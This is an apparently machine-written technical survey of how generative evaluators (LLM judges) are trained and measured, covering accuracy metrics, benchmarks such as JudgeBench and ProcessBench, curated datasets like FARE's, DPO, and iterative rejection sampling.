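# Training generative models to judge other models' outputs: curated data and rejection sampling compared with reinforcement learning

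## What is a generative evaluator, and how is its accuracy measured?

A generative evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the output of another model, the generator, and writes a verdict on it, usually after writing out its reasoning. Its tasks range from picking the better of two essays to deciding whether "0.5" matches "1/2" in an answer key.

The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics are poor substitutes. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), notes that such counts often miss coherence and creativity. A generative evaluator can apply whatever criteria the task calls for and give reasons for its verdicts. Its mistakes matter more now that laboratories train other models on those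 verdicts.

### The evaluator as a function

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FARE, a family of evaluators from Salesforce, and gives a definition that fits nearly all such models. It defines an evaluator as a function from an input (p, q, R) to an output (c, j). The protocol p contains the instructions and grading criteria, q is the question the generator was answering, and R is the set of responses to judge. The critique c is the evaluator's written reasoning, and j is its verdict. The protocol fixes the number of responses in R and the form of a valid verdict, such as "A" or "B", or a whole number from 1 to 5. If the protocol calls for no critique, the output is (∅, j), a direct judgment, which is much shorter and therefore much faster to generate.

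The older tool for the job is the scalar reward model. Underneath it is also a language model, but it writes nothing. It takes a question and one response and returns a single number r. Its training data are pairs of responses in which a person or a program has marked one as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

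P(response 1 is better) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the marked pairs. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula. Add 10 to every score and nothing changes, so a score of 4.5 on its own gives no information about whether an answer is right.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how little a reward model's score reveals. A reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 0.18 gap between the longer wrong answer and the correct one implies a 54.5% probability that the wrong one is preferred. A generative evaluator could make the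 same mistake, but a reader could check its critique.

Reward models and generative evaluators overlap. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluators trained at Meta, including a variant that reads a single response, writes out its reasoning and then gives a score between 0 and 10. This variant does the work of a reward model, but it still counts as a generative evaluator because it writes the score as text after its reasoning.

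### Five tasks

FARE's training covers five tasks. One is pairwise comparison, in which the evaluator picks the better of two answers. If it sees the superposition answer as A and the entanglement answer as B, the correct verdict is "A".

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of step-level error finding in which the generator must find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The generator correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and invalidates the rest of the solution. The evaluator should answer "2", because the error is in the third step and ProcessBench counts steps from 0. For a solution without errors, it should answer "−1". Only the earliest error counts, because there is no good way to decide whether a valid deduction from a false step is itself correct.

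In verification with a reference answer, the evaluator sees one response and the answer key. If the key has "2 and 3" and the response ends with "x = 3 or x = 2", the right verdict is "correct". *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often reject an answer with several values because the values are in a different order from the key. In verification without a reference, the evaluator has no key and must work out whether 2 and 3 solve the equation. When Yan and colleagues removed the key, most of the models they tested lost between 5 and 18 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

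The last task is single rating. For example, a summary that leaves out a news article's main event might get a 2 out of 5.

Li and colleagues warn that an evaluator's skill at one task does not reliably carry over to others, so two ratings are not a reliable substitute for a comparison. An evaluator may rate one response 5 and another 4, then prefer the second in a side-by-side comparison. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. A score on pairwise comparison is therefore weak evidence of skill at rating or verification.

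### What evaluators are for, and why people train them

An evaluator can serve as the judge in a benchmark, grading chatbots on open-ended questions that have no answer key. It can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator shifts towards outputs that score well. It can act as a verifier, deciding whether an answer is correct when simply comparing text strings would fail. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) explores this use in subjects well beyond maths and code. An evaluator can also rerank answers: the generator writes, say, ten, and the user sees only the one the evaluator picks. Speed matters in most of these uses. Yan and colleagues point out that checking an answer with a generative model during training can take about as much computation as producing it.

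At first, people prompted the best general model available to act as a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established this practice by finding that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. People then found that verdicts changed with the order and length of the answers, and that models tended to prefer their own outputs. Judges also struggled with hard questions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gave them pairs of answers to difficult problems, one right and one wrong, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, chose correctly only 51% of the time with a plain prompt.

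Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, seemed like a way to fix these faults with a model small enough to run cheaply, but early attempts had little success. In Tan and colleagues' test, all but two of the fine-tuned judges scored below GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Their explanation, which concerns the data as much as the method, is that the training sets contained too few hard examples to teach any reasoning.

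### Correct verdicts without correct critiques

The main difficulty in training an evaluator is that ordinary fine-tuning needs a complete text to imitate, including the critique, and the data usually don't contain one. As Xu and colleagues note in the FARE paper, a typical dataset has inputs x and correct verdicts j\* but no correct critiques c\*. People who click on the better of two answers, and programs that compare an answer with a key, record a verdict but no explanation.

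An evaluator can be trained by supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by a model. These critiques can come from a stronger "teacher" or from the evaluator itself, by sampling several attempts and keeping those that end in the correct verdict. This works with very large curated datasets, such as FARE's, which has 2.5 million examples.

The other option is reinforcement learning, which needs no example critiques. The evaluator writes its own reasoning, a rule compares its verdict with the label, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. J1 was trained this way on 22,000 pairs. In *J4R*, an earlier paper from the same Salesforce group, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning suits judging because a verdict has so few possible values that a program can check it immediately.

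### Accuracy in one order and in both

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the label. For a scalar reward model tested on pairs of responses, it is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs and 25% when the evaluator must pick the one good answer out of four.

When comparing pairs of answers, many evaluators favour the answer in one position, either first or second. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce bias, reports that the most common remedy is to run each pair twice with the answers swapped. Consistent accuracy counts a pair only if the evaluator picks the correct answer both times. The following example uses four pairs, with the correct answer shown as A in the first run and as B in the second.

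| Pair | Verdict when A is correct | Verdict when B is correct | Same answer chosen twice? | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | B | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | A | no | no |
| 4 | B | A | yes | no |

Accuracy is 75% in the first run and 50% in the second. Consistent accuracy is 50%, because the evaluator judges only pairs 1 and 2 correctly in both runs. Consistency, the share of pairs on which the evaluator gives the same answer in both runs, is 75%. It includes pair 4, which the evaluator gets wrong both times. The evaluator is right about each inconsistent pair in exactly one of the two runs, so average single-order accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the share of inconsistent pairs, which here is 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%.

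In J4R, Xu and colleagues report that CompassJudger-7B, an open evaluator, has 49.1% consistent accuracy and 68.9% consistency on JudgeBench. Its average accuracy in a single order must then be about 64.7%, more than fifteen points higher than its consistent accuracy on the same pairs.

What counts as guessing also changes. A coin toss is right twice running a quarter of the time, so it scores 25%. An evaluator that always picks the first answer scores 0%. One that always picks, say, the longer answer would score about 50% if length had nothing to do with correctness, since its choice survives the swap. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 51% as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh if random means a coin. (They also let judges declare ties. A tie in one order and the right verdict in the other counts as correct, while two ties count as wrong.)

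Papers do not always score the same benchmark by the same rule. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and scored each pair of responses in one order. The J1 and FARE papers do the same, but the J4R paper scores each pair in both orders. CompassJudger-7B's accuracy on PPE's correctness questions is 60.9% in the FARE paper and 44.0% in the J4R paper. The J4R figure covers only three of the five subjects, but the scoring rule probably accounts for most of the gap. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same rule.

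### Other measures

F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and b is the accuracy on solutions without one. For solutions with an error, the evaluator must name the exact step. This measure is meant to penalize evaluators that do much better on one kind of solution than the other. An evaluator that never finds fault gets a = 0% and b = 100%, for an F1 of zero. One with accuracies of 60% and 90% gets 72, slightly below the plain average of 75.

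For ratings on a scale, accuracy is usually measured with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. On FLASK, a set of responses with human ratings, *Prometheus 2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.679 between GPT-4 and people. The larger of the paper's two open evaluators reached 0.555, up from 0.449 for the best earlier model in the same line. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error, so an evaluator that rates every response exactly one point too low still correlates perfectly with the correct ratings. This error doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank responses, but it does a good deal of harm when a fixed threshold decides which ones pass.

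Frick and colleagues also have an evaluator rank 20 chatbots and measure how well its ranking correlates with the one from human votes. An evaluator can do well on this measure while getting many individual pairs wrong, as long as its errors do not favour any particular chatbot. The measure is therefore right for choosing the best chatbot but too forgiving for deciding whether to trust a single verdict.

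A cheaper option is to compare the evaluator with another model. *Prometheus* (2023), the predecessor of Prometheus 2, reports correlation with GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning raised this correlation by 0.20 to 0.49 over the starting model on three outside test sets. Because this measures how closely the evaluator imitates GPT-4, a perfect copy of GPT-4 would get the top score while repeating all of GPT-4's errors.

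Agreement with human labels is also a limited measure of accuracy. If experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time, a judge that matches one expert more often than that has learned something other than quality. Tan and colleagues add that on hard problems, untrained annotators under time pressure tend to prefer answers that look plausible or are longer. Most newer benchmarks therefore take at least some of their labels from questions whose answers can be checked.

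### The benchmarks and their labels

Seven benchmarks carry most of the evidence on trained evaluators.

| Benchmark | Test items | What the evaluator must do | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers | Pick the correct answer | Answer keys and test programs, with a second check by GPT-4o-mini |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 1,483 pairs of GPT-4o answers | Pick the correct answer | Answer keys of existing reasoning tests |
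| PPE | 16,038 preference pairs; 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Pick the preferred answer, or the correct one | Votes by 6,120 visitors to the website Chatbot Arena; answer keys and test programs |
| RM-Bench | About 1,330 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers | Prefer the good answer whatever its style | Human checks for chat, test programs and answer keys for code and maths, harmfulness of the prompt for safety |
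| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, nearly all with one good answer among four | Pick the good answer | Differs by subject: programs, majority votes, model judges, manual checks |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 maths solutions | Name the first wrong step, or none | Agreement of three experts |
| VerifyBench | 2,000 answers, plus 1,000 in a hard set | Decide whether an answer matches a reference | At least two human annotators per answer |

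JudgeBench is based on the idea that if a model sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails, its right and wrong answers will be hard to tell apart. Tan and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on each question and kept only the questions with at least one success and one failure. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style reveals little about which is correct. A drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for GPT-4o itself. ReasoningJudgeBench, which comes from the J4R paper, uses the same procedure on a wider range of sources, from olympiad maths to common-sense puzzles.

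Labels based on an answer key show whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound, so an evaluator that looks only at the final answer isn't penalized for missing bad reasoning. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from ProcessBench, in which experts checked solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and newer models may well do better. Frick and colleagues partly guard against lucky answers by dropping, with some exceptions, any prompt on which fewer than 10% of the sampled answers were right.

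Expert labels are better but cost more. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, had three of them label each solution, and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached this agreement. Because the benchmark leaves out these disputed cases, scores on it probably overstate an evaluator's accuracy a little.

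RM-Bench separates substance from style. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, and each answer is written in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and bullet points. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on the three comparisons in which the good answer has the plainer style. The best reward models of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

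Accuracy on two of the sets can be misleading. In RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on the labels for the 475 factuality prompts, and people only spot-checked them, so an evaluator that makes the same mistakes as those models will score too high. The hard part of VerifyBench contains 709 wrong answers and 291 right ones, so an evaluator that rejects every answer scores 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o's 72.6%. The main VerifyBench set is balanced, so rejecting every answer there scores 50%.

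Researchers still used these tests in 2026. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward models, uses RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses ProcessBench with its special F1 score. Newer work is moving toward testing judges on other kinds of output. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests them on AI agents' calls to software tools, where each verdict is 0, 0.5 or 1.

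### How much of a score is noise

JudgeBench is the test that nearly every paper on trained evaluators reports, and it is small. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its 350 pairs right. Each pair is either right or wrong, so the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 350) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to a test with 164 questions and gets 4 points at 50% accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to 65%. The subject scores are much worse. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs, and 60% on those has a standard error of 7.6 points.

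Larger test sets reduce the standard error. It is 1.3 points for ReasoningJudgeBench's 1,483 pairs. PPE's correctness part has almost 12,800 pairs, which would suggest 0.4 points if the pairs were independent. But Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each prompt, and a judge tends to get pairs from the same prompt all right or all wrong. If that always happened, the effective number of pairs would be 2,555 and the standard error about 1 point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a "clustered" standard error formula for such cases.

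Some of the noise comes from the evaluator rather than the choice of questions, because a model that samples its text can reach a different verdict on a second run. Averaging several runs per item reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared different models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and found that the noise between runs was typically more than twice as large as the noise from the choice of questions.

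Determining whether one evaluator is more accurate than another requires their verdicts on each pair as well as their overall scores. On JudgeBench, FARE's 20-billion-parameter model scores 64.3% and J1's 70-billion-parameter model scores 60.0%, a lead of 15 pairs. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.7 points. The lead would then be 1.2 standard errors, and a gap would need to exceed 7 points to be convincing. But both models judged the same pairs, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends taking that into account. The lead depends only on the pairs where the models disagree, and the fewer of these there are, the smaller its standard error. If the models disagreed on 65 pairs, with FARE right on 40 and J1 on 25, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the lead would fall just short of the usual 95% threshold. If they disagreed on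 only 35, split 25 to 10, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the lead would pass that threshold.

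## How is a large curated training set for evaluators built and used?

Most evaluator datasets contain verdicts but no critiques, so the first fine-tuned evaluators learned from critiques written by GPT-4. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Prometheus (2023) learned from GPT-4's feedback and scores. The training data for Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter evaluator from the same year, included only those sampled GPT-4 judgments whose verdict matched a known label. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this filter treats the sampled critique as a substitute for a correct one. The substitute is loose because, with only two possible verdicts, even a badly reasoned critique has about an even chance of reaching the right one.

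### Millions of human judgments

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, trained Google's evaluator FLAMe without model-written labels. They worried that an evaluator trained on another model's output would pick up that model's biases and factual errors, and that the terms of commercial services forbid using their output to build competing models. FLAMe's training collection has 5.3 million human judgments on 102 tasks, all from earlier research with permissive licences. Each dataset took three to four hours to prepare, because few followed any standard and the team sometimes had to ask the original researchers what a label meant.

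Every sample has instructions, a context and the expected evaluation. In one sample, the evaluator must decide whether a news article supports everything in a summary. The article reports that a London council will sell a Henry Moore sculpture. The summary adds that the sculpted woman sits on a concrete plinth, so the expected answer is "No". More than half of the samples are either comparisons between two responses or ratings of a single response.

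Vu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters, on this collection to produce FLAMe. They sampled tasks in proportion to their size, with a cap of 65,536 examples per task so that the largest datasets would not dominate. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 86.0% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and from 54.8% to 81.1% on LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4 scored 85.9% and 80.6%, so despite these large gains, FLAMe's lead over it is negligible.

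FLAMe was trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 960,000 examples, less than a fifth of the 5.3 million judgments in the collection. Results from two follow-up models suggest that the choice of examples mattered more than their number. For FLAMe-RM, Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe on 400 more examples (50 steps of 8) from an equal mix of four datasets already used in its training, and RewardBench accuracy rose to 87.8%. For FLAMe-Opt-RM, they instead started from PaLM-2 and trained it on 40,000 examples from a reweighted mix, reaching 87.0%.

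To find that mix, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on each task alone, and scored the effect from +2 (clearly helpful) to −1 (harmful). They then gave the most helpful tasks at least 33 times the weight of the leftover tasks. The weakness of this method is that they measured helpfulness on RewardBench itself, which has no separate development set. The reweighting raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on some other tasks. On ContrSearch, a test of which continuation of a text people prefer, FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 48.7%, compared with 69.9% for the original FLAMe.

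### Learning from wrong judgments as well

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only judgments to imitate. Wang and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, argue that an evaluator should also learn which judgments to avoid, and they trained their SFR-Judge models with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training sample contains a preferred judgment y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻ for the same input. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on another evaluator trained this way, gives the probability that DPO pushes towards 1:

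P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(β[log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁺) + log π_ref(y⁻)])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β controls how much departures from that copy count. Suppose the starting model gives the correct judgment a log-probability of −40 and the wrong one −38. Before training, π and π_ref agree, so the bracketed term is 0 and P is 0.5. If training raises the first value to −36 and lowers the second to −44, the bracketed term becomes 10. With β = 0.1, P is then σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss, −log P, falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

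The loss depends only on the gap between the correct and wrong judgments, so it can fall even while the correct judgment becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one's probability drops faster. Wang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct judgment.

Wang and colleagues' 680,000 pairs come in three forms. For about 70%, the teacher model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote 20 judgments per input. The preferred outputs came from judgments with the correct verdict, and the dispreferred ones came from judgments with a wrong verdict. Another 15% are the same kind of pair with the critiques removed. Only a few words in a long critique express the verdict, so the researchers reasoned that these shorter pairs would give a more direct training signal.

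The remaining 15% reverse the task by giving the model a finished evaluation and asking it to reconstruct the response that was evaluated. The real response is the preferred output, and a smaller model's attempt is the dispreferred one.

The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge averaged 80.9% on seven pairwise benchmarks, up from 71.3% for its starting model and above GPT-4o's 76.8%. Removing the training pairs without critiques lowered pairwise accuracy considerably. Removing the reconstruction task hurt comparison and classification but slightly improved ratings. On six of the seven benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tested both orders of the responses and reported the better result, so the averages are higher than they would be if the judge had to be correct in both orders.

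This method can't use an input on which the teacher is always right or always wrong, because each pair needs one correct and one incorrect judgment. In the J4R paper, Xu and colleagues trained comparison models with the same teacher and kept such inputs as direct judgments, with the known label as the target. *FairJudge* instead takes the preferred judgment from a stronger teacher and the dispreferred one from the current judge or a weaker one. This always yields a pair, but if the teacher is wrong and the other judgment is right, training pushes the judge being trained towards the mistake unless a label check removes the pair.

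Other developers also moved to large multi-task sets. CompassJudger is a family of evaluators trained with large-scale supervised fine-tuning. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*, from the evaluator company Atla, describes a fine-tuned model that overfitted its training data and did worse than the base model, so the company tested DPO and a related method. Atla then trained its Selene evaluator with large-scale preference optimization.

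A large and varied training set does not seem to guarantee that an evaluator can judge hard reasoning. In the FARE paper's tests, the ratings from Selene's 8-billion-parameter version correlate well with human ratings on FLASK, at 0.613, but its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench is 21.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. CompassJudger's 32-billion-parameter version scores 54.6% on JudgeBench.

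### How Salesforce built FARE's 2.5 million samples

Xu and colleagues designed FARE's dataset around reasoning. They started with 1.4 million samples from existing datasets, most of them from 2024 or later, with labels from people and from strong language models. Some were made for training evaluators, and others were preference data for training chatbots. Preference data is easy to convert because the preferred and rejected responses form a comparison. Where answers are objectively right or wrong, the preferred response can also serve as the reference in a verification sample, with the rejected response as the incorrect candidate.

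The team wrote a grading rubric by hand for each source dataset, following the original annotators' instructions where they existed. The rubrics matter because the same response can deserve different verdicts under different instructions. A refusal might win a comparison on harmlessness and lose one on helpfulness, and a model that saw both labels without the criteria would be learning from contradictory examples.

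The existing data had too few verification samples. Most of its comparisons were about chat and few were about reasoning, and it lacked the hard new questions that researchers had been writing for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues generated about 1.1 million more samples to fill these gaps.

**Error injection.** For tool use, they started from correct function calls and had a program break them. Suppose a user wants a restaurant table for four at 19:00, and the booking tool requires a whole number called `party_size` and a text field called `time`. The correct call is:

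`{"name": "book_table", "arguments": {"party_size": 4, "time": "19:00"}}`

A script can make four broken versions of a correct tool call: one changes `4` to `"four"`, which has the wrong type, one deletes `time`, one adds an argument that the tool does not accept, and one drops a closing brace. Pairing the correct call with each broken one gives four comparisons, and showing each of the five calls alone gives five verification samples. The labels are certain because the script made the errors.

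But these are errors of form, like those that Xu and colleagues list, and ordinary validation software would catch all of them. A call that books a table for five when the user asked for a different number is well formed, so an evaluator has to understand the request to reject it.

To generate and then grade data for questions with a known answer, the team sampled up to 20 responses per question and checked each against that answer. If 12 of 20 responses are right, the question provides 20 verification samples and up to 96 comparisons (12 × 8), each pairing a right response with a wrong one. If all 20 are right, it provides no comparisons.

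The responses came from 12 reasoning and non-reasoning models in six families, ranging from Mistral's small Ministral-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team also varied the prompts and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. An evaluator trained on responses from a single model might learn to recognize that model's typical errors but miss those of other models. J1's training set is also synthetic, but much smaller.

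Under these grades, as with the answer-key labels in benchmarks, a solution counts as correct if it reaches the right answer, even when its reasoning is faulty. Training on verification samples mislabelled this way teaches the evaluator to overlook such faults.

The finished dataset draws on 24 sources, several of which serve more than one task.

| Task | Sources | Domains | Examples of sources |
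|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 18 | Maths, code, tool use, chat, safety, reasoning in ordinary language | HelpSteer3, MATH, OffsetBias |
| Verification, with or without a reference | 12 | Maths, code, tool use, reasoning in ordinary language | DeepScaleR, SWE-Gym, StrategyQA |
| Step-level error finding | 2 | Maths only | ActPRM, FoVer |
| Single rating | 3 | Chat only | HelpSteer, HelpSteer2, LAMP |

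Comparisons make up 33% of the samples, and single ratings are the smallest group. The step-level data covers only maths, so the set doesn't train FARE to find the first wrong step in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues used n-gram matching to keep test questions out of the training data. This method looks for runs of n consecutive words that a training sample shares with a benchmark. It catches copied questions but can miss paraphrases, and it leaves in data that merely resembles the test. For example, FARE's training data includes preference pairs published with When2Call, a benchmark on when a model should call a tool, ask a question or decline. The 20-billion-parameter FARE gained 15.3 points on When2Call over its starting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, compared with 4.9 points on JudgeBench. Some of the larger gain probably comes from training on the When2Call preference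 pairs.

### What size and variety buy

The usual argument for a large dataset is that random labelling errors cancel out. If annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons at random, a model that fits the labels perfectly gives the better answer a 90% probability and so still picks it. Vu and colleagues relied on this argument when they pooled human judgments of uneven quality. Varied training data is also supposed to help the evaluator handle unfamiliar tasks and criteria, and FLAMe's gains on tasks outside its training collection support that. FLAMe also showed less bias than the commercial models in one test.

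A broadly trained evaluator is also a good starting point for a specialist. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge on 12,500 comparisons of answers based on supplied documents. It reached 55.6% on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests this kind of judging, while the best evaluator they trained from plain Llama-3.1-8B on the same comparisons reached 45.2%. Xu and colleagues found something similar with code. FARE-20B beat gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points at judging the quality of software tests before any specialised training, and training on another 15,000 comparisons added 10.5 more. This is good evidence for large datasets, because the earlier training helped with a task for which little data was available.

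It is harder to tell how much of FARE's own accuracy comes from the number of samples. Its ablations (tests that change one part of the recipe at a time) vary the share of direct judgments and the order of the samples, but do not compare the full dataset with a smaller one of the same quality. The gains over the starting model, gpt-oss-20B, are also uneven. FARE gains 10.5 points on ProcessBench but only 0.6 on RM-Bench, where gpt-oss-20B already scored 89.9%.

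### What a large dataset can get wrong

Adding more data does not remove systematic labeling errors. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, an evaluator trained on a million of their labels learns that preference more firmly than one trained on a thousand. Wrong labels do more harm when developers use labels to filter critiques, as they did for SFR-Judge, because the filter then rejects critiques that reach the right conclusion and keeps those that argue for the wrong one.

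Old data is also a problem, because an evaluator trained on the obvious mistakes of 2022 chatbots may not detect the subtler ones of newer models. Wang and colleagues used only human-labelled responses from 2023 or later, and still expect their evaluator to need new annotations as generators improve. FARE's dataset has the same problem, since its newest generators date from 2025.

Distillation also passes on the teacher model's tendencies. MetaCritique, a method of grading critiques, measures completeness by comparing a critique with one that GPT-4 wrote. In Wang and colleagues' test, Auto-J, which learned from GPT-4, had the highest completeness score, 70.7, just above the much larger SFR-Judge-70B. Auto-J had apparently learned to raise the points that GPT-4 raises, but its critiques scored 76.4 on factual accuracy, compared with 93.1 for SFR-Judge-70B.

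Distillation also has a subtler problem, which Xu and colleagues call distribution shift. The student is trained to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made. Its training data therefore has no examples of recovering from those mistakes. For this reason, most of FARE's training uses judgments sampled from the evaluator itself.

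The smaller FARE model is a partial exception, because Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned its base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on judgments from the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. SFR-Judge-70B is the opposite exception. It started from the same Llama model that served as its teacher, so in effect it learned from its own judgments.

### The case for small data

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results from 6,000 training samples, about 1/400 as many as in FARE's dataset. Its system combines a rubric generator, which reads a question and two responses and writes a few criteria for comparing them, with a judge that applies the criteria. Each was trained on 3,000 samples.

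The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, first analysed each response separately and had to quote the passages that supported its comments. It then wrote a short rubric explaining why one response was better. Finally, it judged the pair again using that rubric, and the researchers discarded rubrics that led to the wrong verdict.

They argue that much of the material in larger rubric datasets is redundant. Most samples in the existing data had at least seven criteria. When they deleted up to three at random and retrained, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

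The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% on RewardBench and 85.8% on RM-Bench. With the same rubric generator but a judge that had not been fine-tuned, the scores were 90.4% and 86.1%. Fine-tuning the judge therefore added little on these two tests, though it added 2.4 points on RMB, a third benchmark. The small gains are not very surprising, because the rubric generator sees both responses before it writes its criteria and can do much of the comparing itself.

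RM-Bench allows a rough comparison with FARE.

| Evaluator | Training samples | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CDRRM-8B | 6,000 | 85.8% |
| FARE-8B | 2.5 million | 79.2% |
| CDRRM-14B | 6,000 | 87.6% |
| FARE-20B | 2.5 million | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B, FARE-20B's starting model | none for judging | 89.9% |

Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the small dataset scores much higher. FARE-20B has the highest score overall, but its base model scored nearly as high before evaluator training. On this benchmark, 2.5 million samples have no visible advantage over 6,000 good ones. However, the comparison favors CDRRM because its sample count leaves out the work of a 235-billion-parameter teacher, and because CDRRM only compares pairs of responses, while FARE also has to verify answers, rate them and find wrong steps. Liu and colleagues show that a model can learn a narrow skill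 from few samples when a much stronger model prepares them.

Wang, Mu and colleagues, in *GRAM-R²* (2026), try to reduce the number of labels needed, rather than the number of samples. Labelled preferences are expensive but unlabelled responses are plentiful, so they use self-training, in which a model is trained further on its own judgments of unlabelled data. The resulting evaluator gives a preference and a written rationale. It outperformed several strong reward models, both scalar and generative, in tests of ranking responses, adapting to new tasks and training a generator.

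Self-training could supply as many samples as FARE has without the cost of collecting labels, but a model that misjudges a pair can also write a rationale for its mistake, and there is no independent label to check it against. FARE's synthetic labels provide that check because they come from answer keys or from errors that a script inserted.

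## How does iterative rejection sampling train an evaluator on its own correct judgments?

Iterative rejection sampling trains an evaluator on critiques it wrote itself, selected using known labels. For FARE, Xu and colleagues split their 2.5 million samples into batches and put each batch through the same four steps.

1. The current evaluator writes K = 4 judgments for every item, each consisting of a critique and a verdict. The sampling temperature is 0.9, high enough for the four to differ.
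2. A program compares the verdicts with the label. It keeps one correct judgment at random and drops the item if there is none.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept judgments updates the evaluator.
4. The updated evaluator moves on to the next batch, which contains only new items.

Suppose the correct verdict is "A" and the four judgments end in A, B, A and A. The program picks one of the three that chose A, and the evaluator trains on the whole text of that judgment. If all four end in B, the item adds nothing to the training data.

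Written as an objective, each round looks for

θₜ₊₁ = argmax_θ Σ log π_θ(y | x)

where θₜ₊₁ stands for the evaluator's new parameters, π_θ(y | x) is the probability of writing judgment y for input x, and the sum runs over the kept judgments. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the evaluator wrote the examples. In practice training starts from the current parameters and takes a limited number of steps towards the maximum.

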